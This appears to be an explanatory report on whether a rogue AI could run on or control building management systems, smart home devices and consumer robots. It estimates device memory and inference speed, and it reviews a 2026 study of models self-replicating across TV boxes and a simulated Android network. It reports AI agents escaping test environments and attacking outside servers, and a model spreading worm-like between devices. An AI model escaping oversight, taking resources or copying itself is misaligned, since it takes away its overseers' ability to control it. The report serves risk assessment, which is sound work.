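# Could a rogue AI run on building automation, smart home devices and consumer robots?

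## What are these devices, and what would it mean for an AI to use them?

A building management system (BMS) is the set of computers, controllers and sensors that runs a building's heating, ventilation, lighting, access and alarms. Smart home devices do a similar job on a smaller scale for a household, and consumer robots can also move around on wheels or legs. All of this equipment belongs to the Internet of things (IoT), meaning everyday objects that contain a computer and a network connection. An AI model is data and software, so in principle it could run on some of these objects or send commands to them from elsewhere. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices of this kind.

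### A building as a network of computers

A building management system (BMS) used to do little more than switch equipment on or off at set times, and its one or two subsystems were not connected to each other. Modern subsystems share information, so a BMS can disable the lifts and open the emergency exits in a fire, or adjust the heating to the weather forecast. *Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (dos Santos, Dagrada and Costante, 2019) describes this change and the three-level layout that engineers have settled on. According to *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems* (2022), the European standard calls these the field, automation and management levels.

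Dos Santos and colleagues use the example of a temperature sensor and a fan. Suppose the sensor is in a meeting room and measures 26 °C. It belongs to the field level, together with the actuators, which are the motors, valves and relays that physically move or switch things. The sensor sends its reading to a controller at the automation level, a small dedicated computer that is often in a cabinet or above the ceiling. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the temperature that the building's operators have chosen, which is 23 °C. The room is too warm, so the controller sends the fan a command to start. It also reports the reading and the fan's state to the supervisory server at the management level, where an operator can watch the whole building on a screen and change the setpoint.

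In this arrangement, the server sets targets and the controller does the minute-by-minute work, so a building usually stays comfortable while the server restarts. Control of the server is much more useful than control of a single controller, because the server reaches every room and a controller reaches mainly the equipment wired to it.

*A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025) describes a working installation that the researchers built at Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, which illustrates the kinds of devices involved. It has six "sites", each representing a complete building zone. A site has controllers for the air handling unit, for a heat source such as a heat pump and for the distribution of heating and cooling, plus room devices for lighting, blinds and temperature. The room devices send requests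 for heat or cooling to the central plant. The installation also has two higher-level management stations, one for operating a site locally and one for coordinating all six. The researchers deliberately mixed manufacturers, whereas a normal building tends to have many controllers from one manufacturer.

Equipment from different makers needs a common way to exchange readings and commands. The most familiar is BACnet, a standard developed by the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. *Exposed BACnet devices*, a case file from DIVD, a Dutch group that finds insecure systems and warns their owners, lists heating, ventilation, lighting, access control and fire detection among BACnet's uses. It also reports that BACnet messages can travel without encryption or proper authentication.

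Consumer devices increasingly share a network with building automation equipment. Building owners add consumer cameras, thermostats and smart lights because these cost much less than industrial parts and are far easier to install. As a result, the distinction between a smart building and a smart home is less clear than it was.

### Homes and robots

A home hub connects and controls the other smart devices in a home. The Philips Hue bridge, for example, is a small box that runs a set of light bulbs. The bulbs use a short-range radio standard called ZigBee, while the owner's phone uses the home network. The bridge plugs into the router and translates between the two. If the bridge goes offline, the bulbs still work from the wall switch. More general hubs connect and control locks, heating and alarms, and many keep a connection open to the manufacturer's servers so that the owner can give commands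 from outside the house.

A smart appliance is an ordinary machine, such as an oven, with a small computer to run the heater and timer and a radio to connect to the network. That computer often has one job and little spare capacity. An Android TV box, by contrast, is a cheap general-purpose computer that runs a version of the operating system most phones use and accepts new programs. This difference matters more than a device's purpose in determining whether an AI could run on it.

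A robot vacuum has the same kinds of parts as a building management system, all in one case. Its sensors detect walls, stairs and furniture, a small computer builds a map and plans a route, and motors drive the wheels and brushes. Most models connect to Wi-Fi and take instructions from a phone app, often through the manufacturer's servers. Some have cameras and microphones.

Humanoid and four-legged robots need more computing to stay upright. One computer typically reads the joint and balance sensors many times a second and corrects the motors. Another, often much more powerful, may handle vision, navigation and speech. Such a robot is effectively one or more computers on the network, equipped with cameras, a battery and limbs.

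### What it takes to run an AI model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as showing the network a great many examples and adjusting the weights whenever it makes mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, so people use the two words almost interchangeably. A model "with 9 billion parameters" is a file of about 9 billion numbers and some instructions for using them.

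AI models vary enormously in size. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) gives an estimate of more than 5 trillion parameters for some leading models, which have to run in data centres, and a few billion for the small ones that might fit on household hardware.

Inference is the use of a model after training, for example to write a travel plan. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the computer has to work through all the weights or a large share of them. The device therefore needs room for the weights in memory that its processor can read quickly. It doesn't need the training data or the expensive hardware used to train the model.

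Quantisation makes a model's file smaller by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, and storing them at 4 bits instead shrinks the file to about a quarter of the size. The model's answers get somewhat worse, though often by less than one might expect.

A developer's control over a model depends on who holds the weights. Companies keep the weights of their closed models on their own servers, where they can monitor customers' requests and refuse service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

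A model alone only produces output. To act, it needs a second piece of software, usually called scaffolding, and the combination is an AI agent. In the setup described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, and the scaffolding carries it out on a computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back for the next step. The two parts can be in different places. In those tests, the scaffolding ran on a virtual machine while the weights of GPT-4 and Claude stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The scaffolding can be a small program, so the weights make up most of what a device would have to store.

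### Rogue AI and self-copying

A rogue AI is an AI agent that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. An AI can become rogue through its own actions, or a person can deliberately release it to act that way.

Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether an AI could escape. On July 21 OpenAI reported that an agent in one of its internal tests had left its sealed research environment, reached the open internet and got into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found that its models had sometimes attacked outside systems. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own, and none tried to copy itself. The models were working on a hacking exercise set by the evaluators and were mistaken about which computers were part of it. In one case the model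 recognized that the machine was unrelated to the test and stopped without being told to.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a think-tank analysis, takes a sterner view of the OpenAI case, classing it as both unauthorised acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The two readings are compatible. If what makes an AI rogue is loss of human control rather than motive, these agents were rogue, at least for a while. They did not set themselves up to run on other people's hardware, which a lasting escape would involve.

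If someone releases an AI deliberately, the AI need not misbehave, because it may be doing exactly what it was told to do. Bengio and colleagues mention malice as a motive, along with the belief that less human control over AI would be a good thing. They are unsure how common such motives are and whether the people who hold them could direct a capable system. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reported a technical demonstration in which researchers built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. They used a freely downloadable model, so they did not need any AI company's services.

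Bengio and colleagues say the more common concern is misalignment, in which the AI itself acts against its developers' intentions. For household devices, deliberate misuse by people may well be more common, because anyone can download and instruct most of the models small enough to run on them. An escaping agent would have to get past its supervisors and then either fit on the device or keep its weights somewhere else.

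Researchers have had a name for the self-sustaining version of the problem since 2023: autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that was then called ARC Evals. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own:

- earn an income, say by freelancing or by crime online
- turn that income, or whatever else it has, into extra computing power
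- install its weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" deliberately leaves escape out of its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), because someone may leak or steal a model's weights, and the developers would still want to know what the model could do afterwards. In the paper's tests, four agents built on 2023 models tried twelve tasks that the researchers thought were easier than real ARA, and completed only the easiest.

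Later definitions differ in emphasis. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes an early Anthropic variant that puts more weight on exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. Zhou and Freeman describe ARA as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and don't mention earning money. This shorter version suits cheap devices better. An agent that takes over other people's equipment pays no rent, so it could persist without many of the abilities on the 2023 list.

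### Host, relay and instrument

ARA covers only some of what an AI might do with a building or a home. Three uses need separate treatment.

A device is a host when it runs the model. In the October 2026 study, for example, Nolan reports that the researchers divided one model among a group of Android TV boxes, each of which ran a small piece, because no single box had enough memory. Whether devices could plausibly host a model depends largely on whether the weights fit, whether the processor can work through them fast enough for the agent to get anything done, and whether the agent can get the software working on unfamiliar hardware. Most building controllers and ovens probably have too little memory to be hosts.

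A relay passes on traffic or commands for a model that runs elsewhere. The machine-learning security blog CleverHans describes a worm that works this way, with machines that have strong graphics processors doing the reasoning for lightweight agents on weaker devices. The weak device needs only a network connection and room for a small program, so the size of the model hardly matters. Using a device as a relay depends on whether it is insecure enough to take over and whether the agent has a dependable computer to run on elsewhere. If someone finds that computer and switches it off, the relays have nothing to pass on. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of hosts to be hard to shut down largely because it doesn't depend on a central computer.

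A device used as an instrument acts on the physical world. dos Santos and colleagues describe a case that did not involve AI. A former employee of a Dutch supermarket used old credentials to log in to its building automation system from Norway and shut down the cooling for stored medicines. The store's managers reacted quickly and contained the damage. The intruder ran no software on the cooling equipment, needing only the access to give the command and some knowledge of what it would do.

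When an AI uses a device as an instrument, the main questions are how much authority it has over the device and what the consequences could be. Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI's surroundings that affect how badly a loss of control could turn out: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can reach them through, and what it has permission to do. A mechanical safety cut-out on a boiler, or a manager who notices a warm refrigerator, limits the harm however clever the AI is.

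A device can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A ventilation controller could not realistically host a model, but an AI that controlled one in a hospital could cause serious physical effects. A TV box has some room for a model but controls almost nothing physical. The larger walking robots might do well on all three tests, though there are far fewer of them than TV boxes.

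## How much computing power do the devices offer?

Most building controllers are far too small to run a language model. Home hubs and TV boxes with 4 GB of memory can run a very small one, and at least one new humanoid robot has more memory than most desktop PCs. The amount of memory on a device determines whether a model fits, and the speed at which data moves from memory to the processor limits how fast the model can write. Both matter more than the processor's advertised speed.

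### What is inside the devices

A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, or a thousand megabytes (MB), and a byte is eight bits. Memory here means the fast working memory a processor uses while the device is on. Storage is slower and keeps files when the power is off.

Field controllers, which each run a single piece of equipment such as a fan unit, vary in memory by a factor of about 500. The simple ABB controller in the data sheet *Cylon CBV* has roughly 1 MB. *FBVi 2U4 4T*, the sheet for a stronger ABB model, lists 512 MB, and Delta Controls' *Red5 FIELD V440 Catalog Sheet* (2025) lists 256 MB. Published figures are not always reliable. A copy of an Alerton sheet on manuals.plus lists 16 MB of memory and 64 MB of storage, while Honeywell, which owns the Alerton brand, lists 128 MB and 512 MB for a similar controller. Both of Honeywell's figures are exactly eight times larger, so somebody probably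 wrote megabytes instead of megabits.

A supervisory controller coordinates a group of field controllers and is more capable than they are. Tridium's *JACE 9000*, a current example, has 2 GB of memory. Large sites often have a BMS server above the supervisory controllers. This is an ordinary PC or rack server, so its memory depends on which machine the owner bought.

Nabu Casa's *Home Assistant Green Datasheet* (2024) describes a smart home hub with 4 GB of memory. According to CNX Software, the hub's main chip includes a small AI accelerator, or circuits designed for neural network arithmetic. The TV boxes that Nolan describes also have 4 GB of memory and cost about $55 each.

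Computing power varies widely among robots, even within one company's range. According to the *G1 Brochure* (2025), the basic version of Unitree's small G1 humanoid has an eight-core processor and no separate AI computer, while the EDU version adds an NVIDIA Jetson Orin. Robots Asia's *Unitree G1 Humanoid* identifies the Orin as a 16 GB model. Unitree lists two Intel processors and an NVIDIA module with 128 GB for a newer humanoid that is 1.82 metres tall.

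The table gives accelerator speeds in TOPS or TFLOPS, both of which count trillions of operations per second.

| Device | Memory | Processor | AI accelerator | Storage | Operating system or platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple field controller (Cylon CBV) | about 1 MB | 32-bit, 72 MHz | none | 1 MB | maker's firmware |
| Strong field controller (Red5 FIELD V440) | 256 MB | dual-core Arm Cortex-A7 | none advertised | 4 GB | maker's firmware |
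| Supervisory controller (JACE 9000) | 2 GB | quad-core NXP i.MX8M+ | none advertised | 8 GB | Niagara 4 |
| BMS server | varies, often 16 GB or more | desktop or server chip | graphics card in some | varies | usually Windows or Linux |
| Home hub (Home Assistant Green) | 4 GB | quad-core Arm Cortex-A55, 1.8 GHz | 0.8 TOPS | 32 GB | Home Assistant OS |
| Android TV box | 4 GB | varies | varies | varies | Android |
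| Small humanoid (Unitree G1 EDU) | 16 GB on the AI module | eight-core | Jetson Orin NX, 100 TOPS | – | – |
| Large humanoid (Unitree) | 128 GB on the AI module | Intel Core i5 and i7, plus a 14-core Arm chip | Jetson T5000, 2,070 TFLOPS | supports solid-state drives | – |

The memory in smart speakers, cameras and robot vacuums is harder to estimate, because their makers seldom advertise it. Compressing video or planning a route around a living room doesn't need many gigabytes, and manufacturers have good reason to use the cheapest part that works. Most of these devices therefore probably fall between the strong field controller and the home hub in memory, and simple cameras probably have less than either.

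### The memory test

The memory a model needs is easy to estimate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 9 billion parameters needs about 4.5 GB for its weights. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes. The table compares the memory that several models need with the memory in a 4 GB TV box and a 256 MB building controller. 256 MB is a generous amount for a building controller.

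| Model | Weights | Number of 4 GB boxes | Number of 256 MB controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 GB | about 0.1 | 2 |
| 9 billion, 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 1.1 | 18 |
| 26 billion, 4 bits | 13 GB | 3.3 | 51 |
| 26 billion, 16 bits | 52 GB | 13 | 203 |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 625 | about 9,800 |

The last row shows the size of some leading models, as estimated in the previous section. A model that size would need 625 TV boxes, more than any home has, so a rogue copy could use household equipment as relays or instruments but could not realistically run on it.

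Real models differ a little from the estimate. *Gemma 4*, a reference page on Google's family of open-weight models, lists 15.6 GB for the 26-billion-parameter version at 4 bits, about a fifth more than the formula gives. Developers often keep some of the weights at a higher precision, which may explain the gap. The names of small models can also understate their size. Google calls its smallest Gemma 4 model E2B, for an "effective" 2 billion parameters, but the file takes 9.6 GB at 16 bits, which implies nearly 5 billion parameters. At 4 bits it takes 3.2 GB.

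A 4 GB device may not have room for that, because it also has to run its operating system and do its own job. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, October 2026) reports a test on a 4 GB board that was already running part of a house and had about 3 GB free. A 1-billion-parameter model, a 768 MB file, ran comfortably and used at most 1.3 GB. The 4-billion-parameter version of the same model needed an estimated 3.6 GB, and Saxton's script blocked it from starting.

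The other term in the formula, working memory, consists mostly of the key-value cache, which stores data about the text so far so that the model doesn't have to process everything again for each new word. The cache is small for short texts. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 140 GB of weights and less than 1.4 GB of cache and related data. But the cache grows with the text, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that with very long texts it can equal or exceed the size of the weights. This matters for agents because the scaffolding sends the model a longer record at every step. On a small device, a more capable model leaves less memory for the agent to keep track of its task.

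### Why memory limits speed

The small pieces that a language model writes are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. The processor has to fetch the weights from memory afresh for every token. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that means moving 140 GB to produce a single token. Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, so there is a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

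A faster processor often doesn't help much because memory can't supply data quickly enough, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains. A modern desktop or server processor can do about a trillion operations a second but receives only about 50 GB a second from memory, so it would have to do 20 operations with each byte to stay busy. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte and needs one multiplication and one addition, which comes to four operations per byte. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle about four-fifths of the time.

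By this rule, such a PC could run the 9-billion-parameter model at no more than 11 tokens per second (50 ÷ 4.5). The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 can be faster because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. It uses 3.8 billion at a time, according to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement. That is about 1.9 GB at 4 bits, which gives a limit of 26 tokens per second. The whole model still has to be in memory, since the next token may need different weights.

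Hardware doesn't always come close to its peak memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of four NVIDIA data-centre chips, in which the chip with the slowest memory reached about 81% of its peak and the chip with the fastest memory reached only 27%. Cheap devices might therefore come fairly close to their own, much lower limits.

Measurements on small boards mostly support this. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) tested 25 models, all at 4 bits, on three boards. The cheapest, a Raspberry Pi 4 with the same memory and price as the TV boxes, usually generated fewer than 5 tokens per second with models of a billion parameters or more. The newer Raspberry Pi 5 generated 5 to 15 tokens per second with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A $130 Orange Pi 5 Pro ran models of 3 to 7 billion parameters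 at 1.5 to 5 tokens per second. Saxton's board generated about 13 tokens per second with the 768 MB model, which implies it read about 10 GB of weights per second.

*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5 running 4-bit models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters produced less than 0.4 tokens per second, over ten times slower than Nguyen and Nguyen found. These figures include the wait for the first token, but that explains only a small part of the difference. They are also far below what the board's memory should allow, so the other measurements are probably a better guide.

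Whether these speeds are adequate depends on what the agent is doing. Saxton's board would take about 15 seconds to write a 200-token action. Reading a long prompt could take much longer. The board read about 37 tokens per second, so a fresh 10,000-token record of earlier work would take four and a half minutes. Arithmetic speed, not bandwidth, limits reading because the processor can apply each weight to many tokens at once, and small processors do arithmetic slowly.

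### Sharing a model between devices

If no single device has enough memory for a model, several can share it. A model is a stack of layers, and each device can hold a few of them. The first device does its part of the calculation and sends the result, typically a few thousand numbers, to the second, and so on until the last device produces a token. Each token depends on the one before, so the first device can't start on the next token until the last device has finished.

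Ten devices offer ten times the memory of one, but they don't generate a single answer ten times faster. They still have to read all the model's weights, one device after another, and every handover adds a delay. Suppose a handover takes 10 milliseconds over home Wi-Fi. With 15 devices in a ring, handovers would take 150 milliseconds per token, limiting the group to fewer than 7 tokens per second even without computing time. Dividing each layer among the devices would let them work simultaneously, but they would then have to exchange results at every layer. According to *Distributed On-Device LLM Inference With Over-the-Air Computation* (2025), communication largely determines how well such systems perform.

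Published results vary widely. In *Prima.cpp*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four consumer devices in a home cluster at 674 milliseconds per token, or about 1.5 tokens per second. The 15 TV boxes in the Anthropic demonstration produced 0.39 tokens per second with a much smaller model, according to Saxton. At that speed, a 200-token action would take over eight minutes. If someone unplugged one box, the model would also stop working until another device took over the layers that box held.

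### What small models can do

The memory limit matters less if small models are good enough, and they have improved greatly. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, from 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks ranging from following an instruction to planning over many steps under persistent constraints. Small and medium-sized models were good enough for much of the short, structured work with software tools. Overall, the strongest open-weight model matched GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. Larger models still had an advantage on tasks that needed deeper planning.

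*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are now sufficient for most of what a personal assistant does. It cites a 4-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at searching for information. However, it is a position paper, and it acknowledges that small models are still substantially worse at open-ended scientific reasoning, writing code from vague instructions, and tasks that need a lot of knowledge about the world. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that purpose-built agent models of 8 and 30 billion parameters achieve strong results with tools but still have difficulty with very open-ended or long tasks.

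These weaknesses matter for a rogue agent, which would have to work for a long time on unfamiliar equipment with nobody to correct it. It might do better than the general results suggest, since in one of Zhou and Freeman's tests a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. But setting up a model is one fairly well-defined job, and staying in operation would involve many such jobs in a row.

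Within a single model family, size still makes a clear difference. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, the *Gemma 4* reference page gives 77.1% for the 26-billion-parameter model, 52.0% for E4B and 44.0% for E2B. Of these, only E2B has much chance of running on a 4 GB device. Across families, the relationship between size and performance is weaker. Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) found in *Agentic Performance at the Edge* that the quality of agents built on models of about 8 billion parameters or smaller depended on the choice of model and how it worked with its tools, as well as on size.

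Below 2 billion parameters, reliability becomes a serious problem. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), which examines models of this size, warns against assuming that any given one can issue correctly formed commands to other software. Special training and checks on the output help. In Saxton's test, the 1-billion-parameter model had a list of three devices and an instruction to refuse requests for anything else. It correctly turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33, but when asked for a garage light that wasn't on the list, it produced a command to switch it on. It passed six of eight checks. Six prompts on one evening are too few to establish an error rate, but an agent that made mistakes anywhere near that often would struggle to complete a task with dozens of steps.

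### Which devices could be hosts

A useful model for an autonomous agent probably needs at least several billion parameters at present. The large humanoid could easily host one on its own. Its AI module has enough memory for any Gemma 4 model at full 16-bit precision, and its bandwidth of 273 GB per second would allow up to 60 tokens per second with a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The G1 EDU's 16 GB module could also hold a model of that size, if the robot's own software left enough room. A basic G1, which lacks the module, is a much weaker candidate. Unlike a box under a television, a robot also needs charging, and the large humanoid runs for only about three hours at a time.

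Building management system (BMS) servers are in the same class as the better-equipped robots, not the controllers they supervise. A PC with 16 GB of memory could hold a 9-billion-parameter model, and one with 32 GB could hold the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Even at a third of its theoretical top speed, the larger PC would run that model more than 20 times faster than the 15 TV boxes did. The server is therefore by far the most likely place for a rogue AI to run inside a BMS.

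A TV box or 4 GB home hub can run a 1- or 2-billion-parameter model on its own, which might be enough for simple, repetitive steps. To run a more capable model, these devices would have to work as a group. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page advertises E2B and E4B as running on phones and Raspberry Pi boards with "near-zero latency", but speeds measured on similar hardware suggest they would be much slower. A JACE 9000, with 2 GB, might barely be able to run the 1-billion-parameter model alongside its normal work.

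Field controllers can't realistically host a model, even in groups. Together, 18 of the 256 MB controllers would have enough memory for a 9-billion-parameter model if they did nothing else, but the Delta controller communicates over a serial cable at no more than 76,800 bits per second. Models of around this size commonly pass about 4,000 numbers from layer to layer, so sending them from one controller to the next at 16 bits per number would take roughly 0.85 seconds. Passing the result along all 18 controllers would take over 14 seconds per token and fill the cable that the building needs for its own messages. Some controllers have much faster Ethernet connections, which would remove that obstacle but not the shortage of memory. Most smart speakers, cameras and vacuums can't realistically host a model either, though the best-equipped ones may be closer to a home hub.

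### Are new devices getting stronger?

The change is clearest in robots. NVIDIA says its Jetson Thor computer, used in the large humanoid, has up to 7.5 times the AI performance of the earlier AGX Orin. This somewhat overstates the gain, because Thor's rating of 2,070 in NVIDIA's table counts 4-bit operations, while the AGX Orin's 275 counts 8-bit ones. Memory bandwidth is a better guide to performance at writing text. The small Jetson Orin Nano that Renney and colleagues tested is rated at 67 TOPS and has a bandwidth of 102 GB per second. Thor's headline performance is about 31 times higher, but its bandwidth is less than 3 times higher. The increase in memory matters more for hosting an AI. Thor has 128 GB, compared with 8 GB on the Nano and 64 GB on the AGX Orin.

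Building equipment is improving more slowly. According to Innon's *JCX9005* product page, the JACE 9000 has twice the memory and storage of the model it replaced, but that is still only 2 GB of memory. Home hubs have begun to include AI accelerators, but the one in the Home Assistant Green performs 0.8 trillion operations a second, about 1% of the Orin Nano's figure, and an accelerator doesn't reduce the memory a model needs. Better parts are available. Renney and colleagues tested a $99.90 module, 54 millimetres square, that ran models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters at roughly 2 to 3 tokens per second while drawing about 1.4 watts. A manufacturer could put something similar in a hub if customers wanted a voice assistant that worked offline.

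Cost may slow the growth of memory in these devices. Nguyen and Nguyen priced an 8 GB Raspberry Pi 5 at about $80 in 2025, and Renney and colleagues listed the same board at $222.75 in 2026. The two prices may not include the same accessories or taxes, but if much of the increase comes from the price of memory, the makers of $55 boxes have a strong incentive not to add more.

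## Has an AI model been shown to run on and spread across cheap devices?

In a study published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman ran a fairly capable model on real TV boxes. In a separate test, an AI agent spread a small model through a simulated network of Android devices. They have not shown a model that both runs on cheap devices and copies itself to more of them. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

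The study contains several experiments with different models and hardware, and combining their results can make the findings sound more alarming than they are. No 26-billion-parameter model spread from one TV box to another, for example.

*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes four stages an AI must complete to spread: find another device, gain the ability to run programs on it, get a model working there, and continue spreading from it. For decades, conventional worms have done all of this except get a model working. They are usually small programs written for a known kind of machine. A model has gigabytes of weights and needs supporting software that suits the device's processor and operating system, which human programmers can spend hours getting right. Much of the study therefore examines whether an AI can do this unaided.

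### Running a model on TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, connected them to one local network and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 among them. Each box handled two of the model's layers, 量子位 reports. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, without an AI agent, and the model did not spread to other devices.

The group's speed of 0.39 tokens per second is about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 170 actions of 200 tokens each, not counting the time the model would need to read the results. This is very slow, but an agent that nobody noticed could still get something done by working around the clock for weeks.

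Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real group would probably have to include boxes in several homes and pass its results over the internet. The extra delay might be much shorter than the 2.6 seconds or so that each token already took. If every handover took an extra 50 milliseconds, 15 handovers would add 0.75 seconds, and the speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens per second. Keeping 15 boxes in different homes switched on and connected would be a harder problem than the delay, and the experiment did not test it.

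Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto whose team published a study of AI worms in June, considers this experiment the new part of the work. He thinks Anthropic has shown that several cheap devices can run an AI model together, without one powerful machine (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*). The wider warning didn't surprise him, and he said researchers had known "for a while now" that AI makes a new form of worm possible.

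Li, Li and colleagues had already split a much larger model across four consumer devices in 2025, and it ran faster. But they used the sort of computers and phones that people buy for demanding work, whereas a $55 TV box is close to the cheapest device on sale that can run new programs at all. Since October, it has been harder to argue that equipment this weak is useful to an AI only as a relay, which was a reasonable view before then.

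### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

In another experiment by Zhou and Freeman, an AI agent installed the model. This was the test in which a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The agent read the error messages, worked out what was missing and tried again until the model ran. 量子位 identifies the agent as Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and says the machines included a Jetson Nano board, a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card.

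Adaptability is the main thing an AI would add to a worm. Papernot explains that older worms exploited one specific flaw and could spread only to machines that had it, while AI-driven software can adapt to each device it reaches. Household devices use many different processors and versions of Android and Linux, so adaptability should be more useful there than in a data centre full of identical servers.

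Two details make the result less impressive. The agent installed Llama 3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, rather than a copy of itself. Since the two are nearly the same size, the agent could probably have installed its own weights with similar effort, though a newer model sometimes needs newer supporting software. The hardware was also mixed and included an RTX 4090, one of the most powerful graphics cards ever sold to consumers. A PC with one costs far more than any home hub.

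The agent's own size is a bigger problem. A 9-billion-parameter model does not fit on a single 4 GB box even at 4 bits per parameter, so the agent would need either a device with more memory or a group of cheap ones before it could install anything.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether copies could learn from earlier copies by letting small models leave notes for later generations. Each generation was one round of copying. The models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation. Nolan reports that their success rate rose to as much as 84% in later generations.

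The notes give the new copy a record of what went wrong last time, so it can avoid repeating the mistake, but they do not change the model's weights. This is a modest form of the adaptation in the definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. At a 45% success rate, an agent needs about 2.2 attempts for each success on average, and at 84% it needs about 1.2, assuming that it can try again after a failure and that its attempts are independent.

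It is less clear how far the improvement would carry over to other equipment. Notes about one type of device presumably help most with the same type, so a population that moved on to a different range of TV boxes might fall back towards 45%. Notes also take up memory when the model reads them, and small devices have little memory. The 84% figure is the later generations' best result, not their average.

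The 45% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the 8 out of 9 counts the hardware types on which inference ran at least once, so the two figures are consistent.

### Spreading through a simulated network

To test whether a worm could spread, the researchers used eight cloud computers running an Android emulator, a program that makes a computer behave like an Android device. A firewall separated the network from the outside world. The researchers planted the worm on one machine and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself to each and setting up a working model there.

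GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle. Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can do so, which suggests that some closed models succeeded too.

Five trials are too few to measure reliability precisely. With four successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Still, a model that usually failed would be unlikely to succeed four times out of five, and the one trial that was not fully successful came close.

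Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Small error rates are enough to cause this. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete the job only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it will complete the job 82% of the time. A small model can therefore be nearly as good as a large one on separate tasks but much worse at the whole job. For the same reason, a moderate improvement in reliability could quite suddenly turn frequent failure into frequent success.

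The network was much easier to spread through than a real one. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Each emulated device had an open port (a point where a computer accepts connections) that required no login. Zhou and Freeman say this makes their result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

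GLM-5.2 also did not run on the devices it spread to, because they were too small for it. It directed the work from a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. Zhou and Freeman argue that defenders would struggle to stop a replicator that doesn't depend on any one computer, but the worm in their test network did depend on one. Turning off the server would have stopped the spreading, though the 8-billion-parameter copies would presumably have kept running.

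The table sorts the steps of a real outbreak by the kind of evidence the study provides.

| Step | What happened in the study | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Running a capable model on cheap devices | 15 real TV boxes shared a 26-billion-parameter model that people had installed | Demonstrated |
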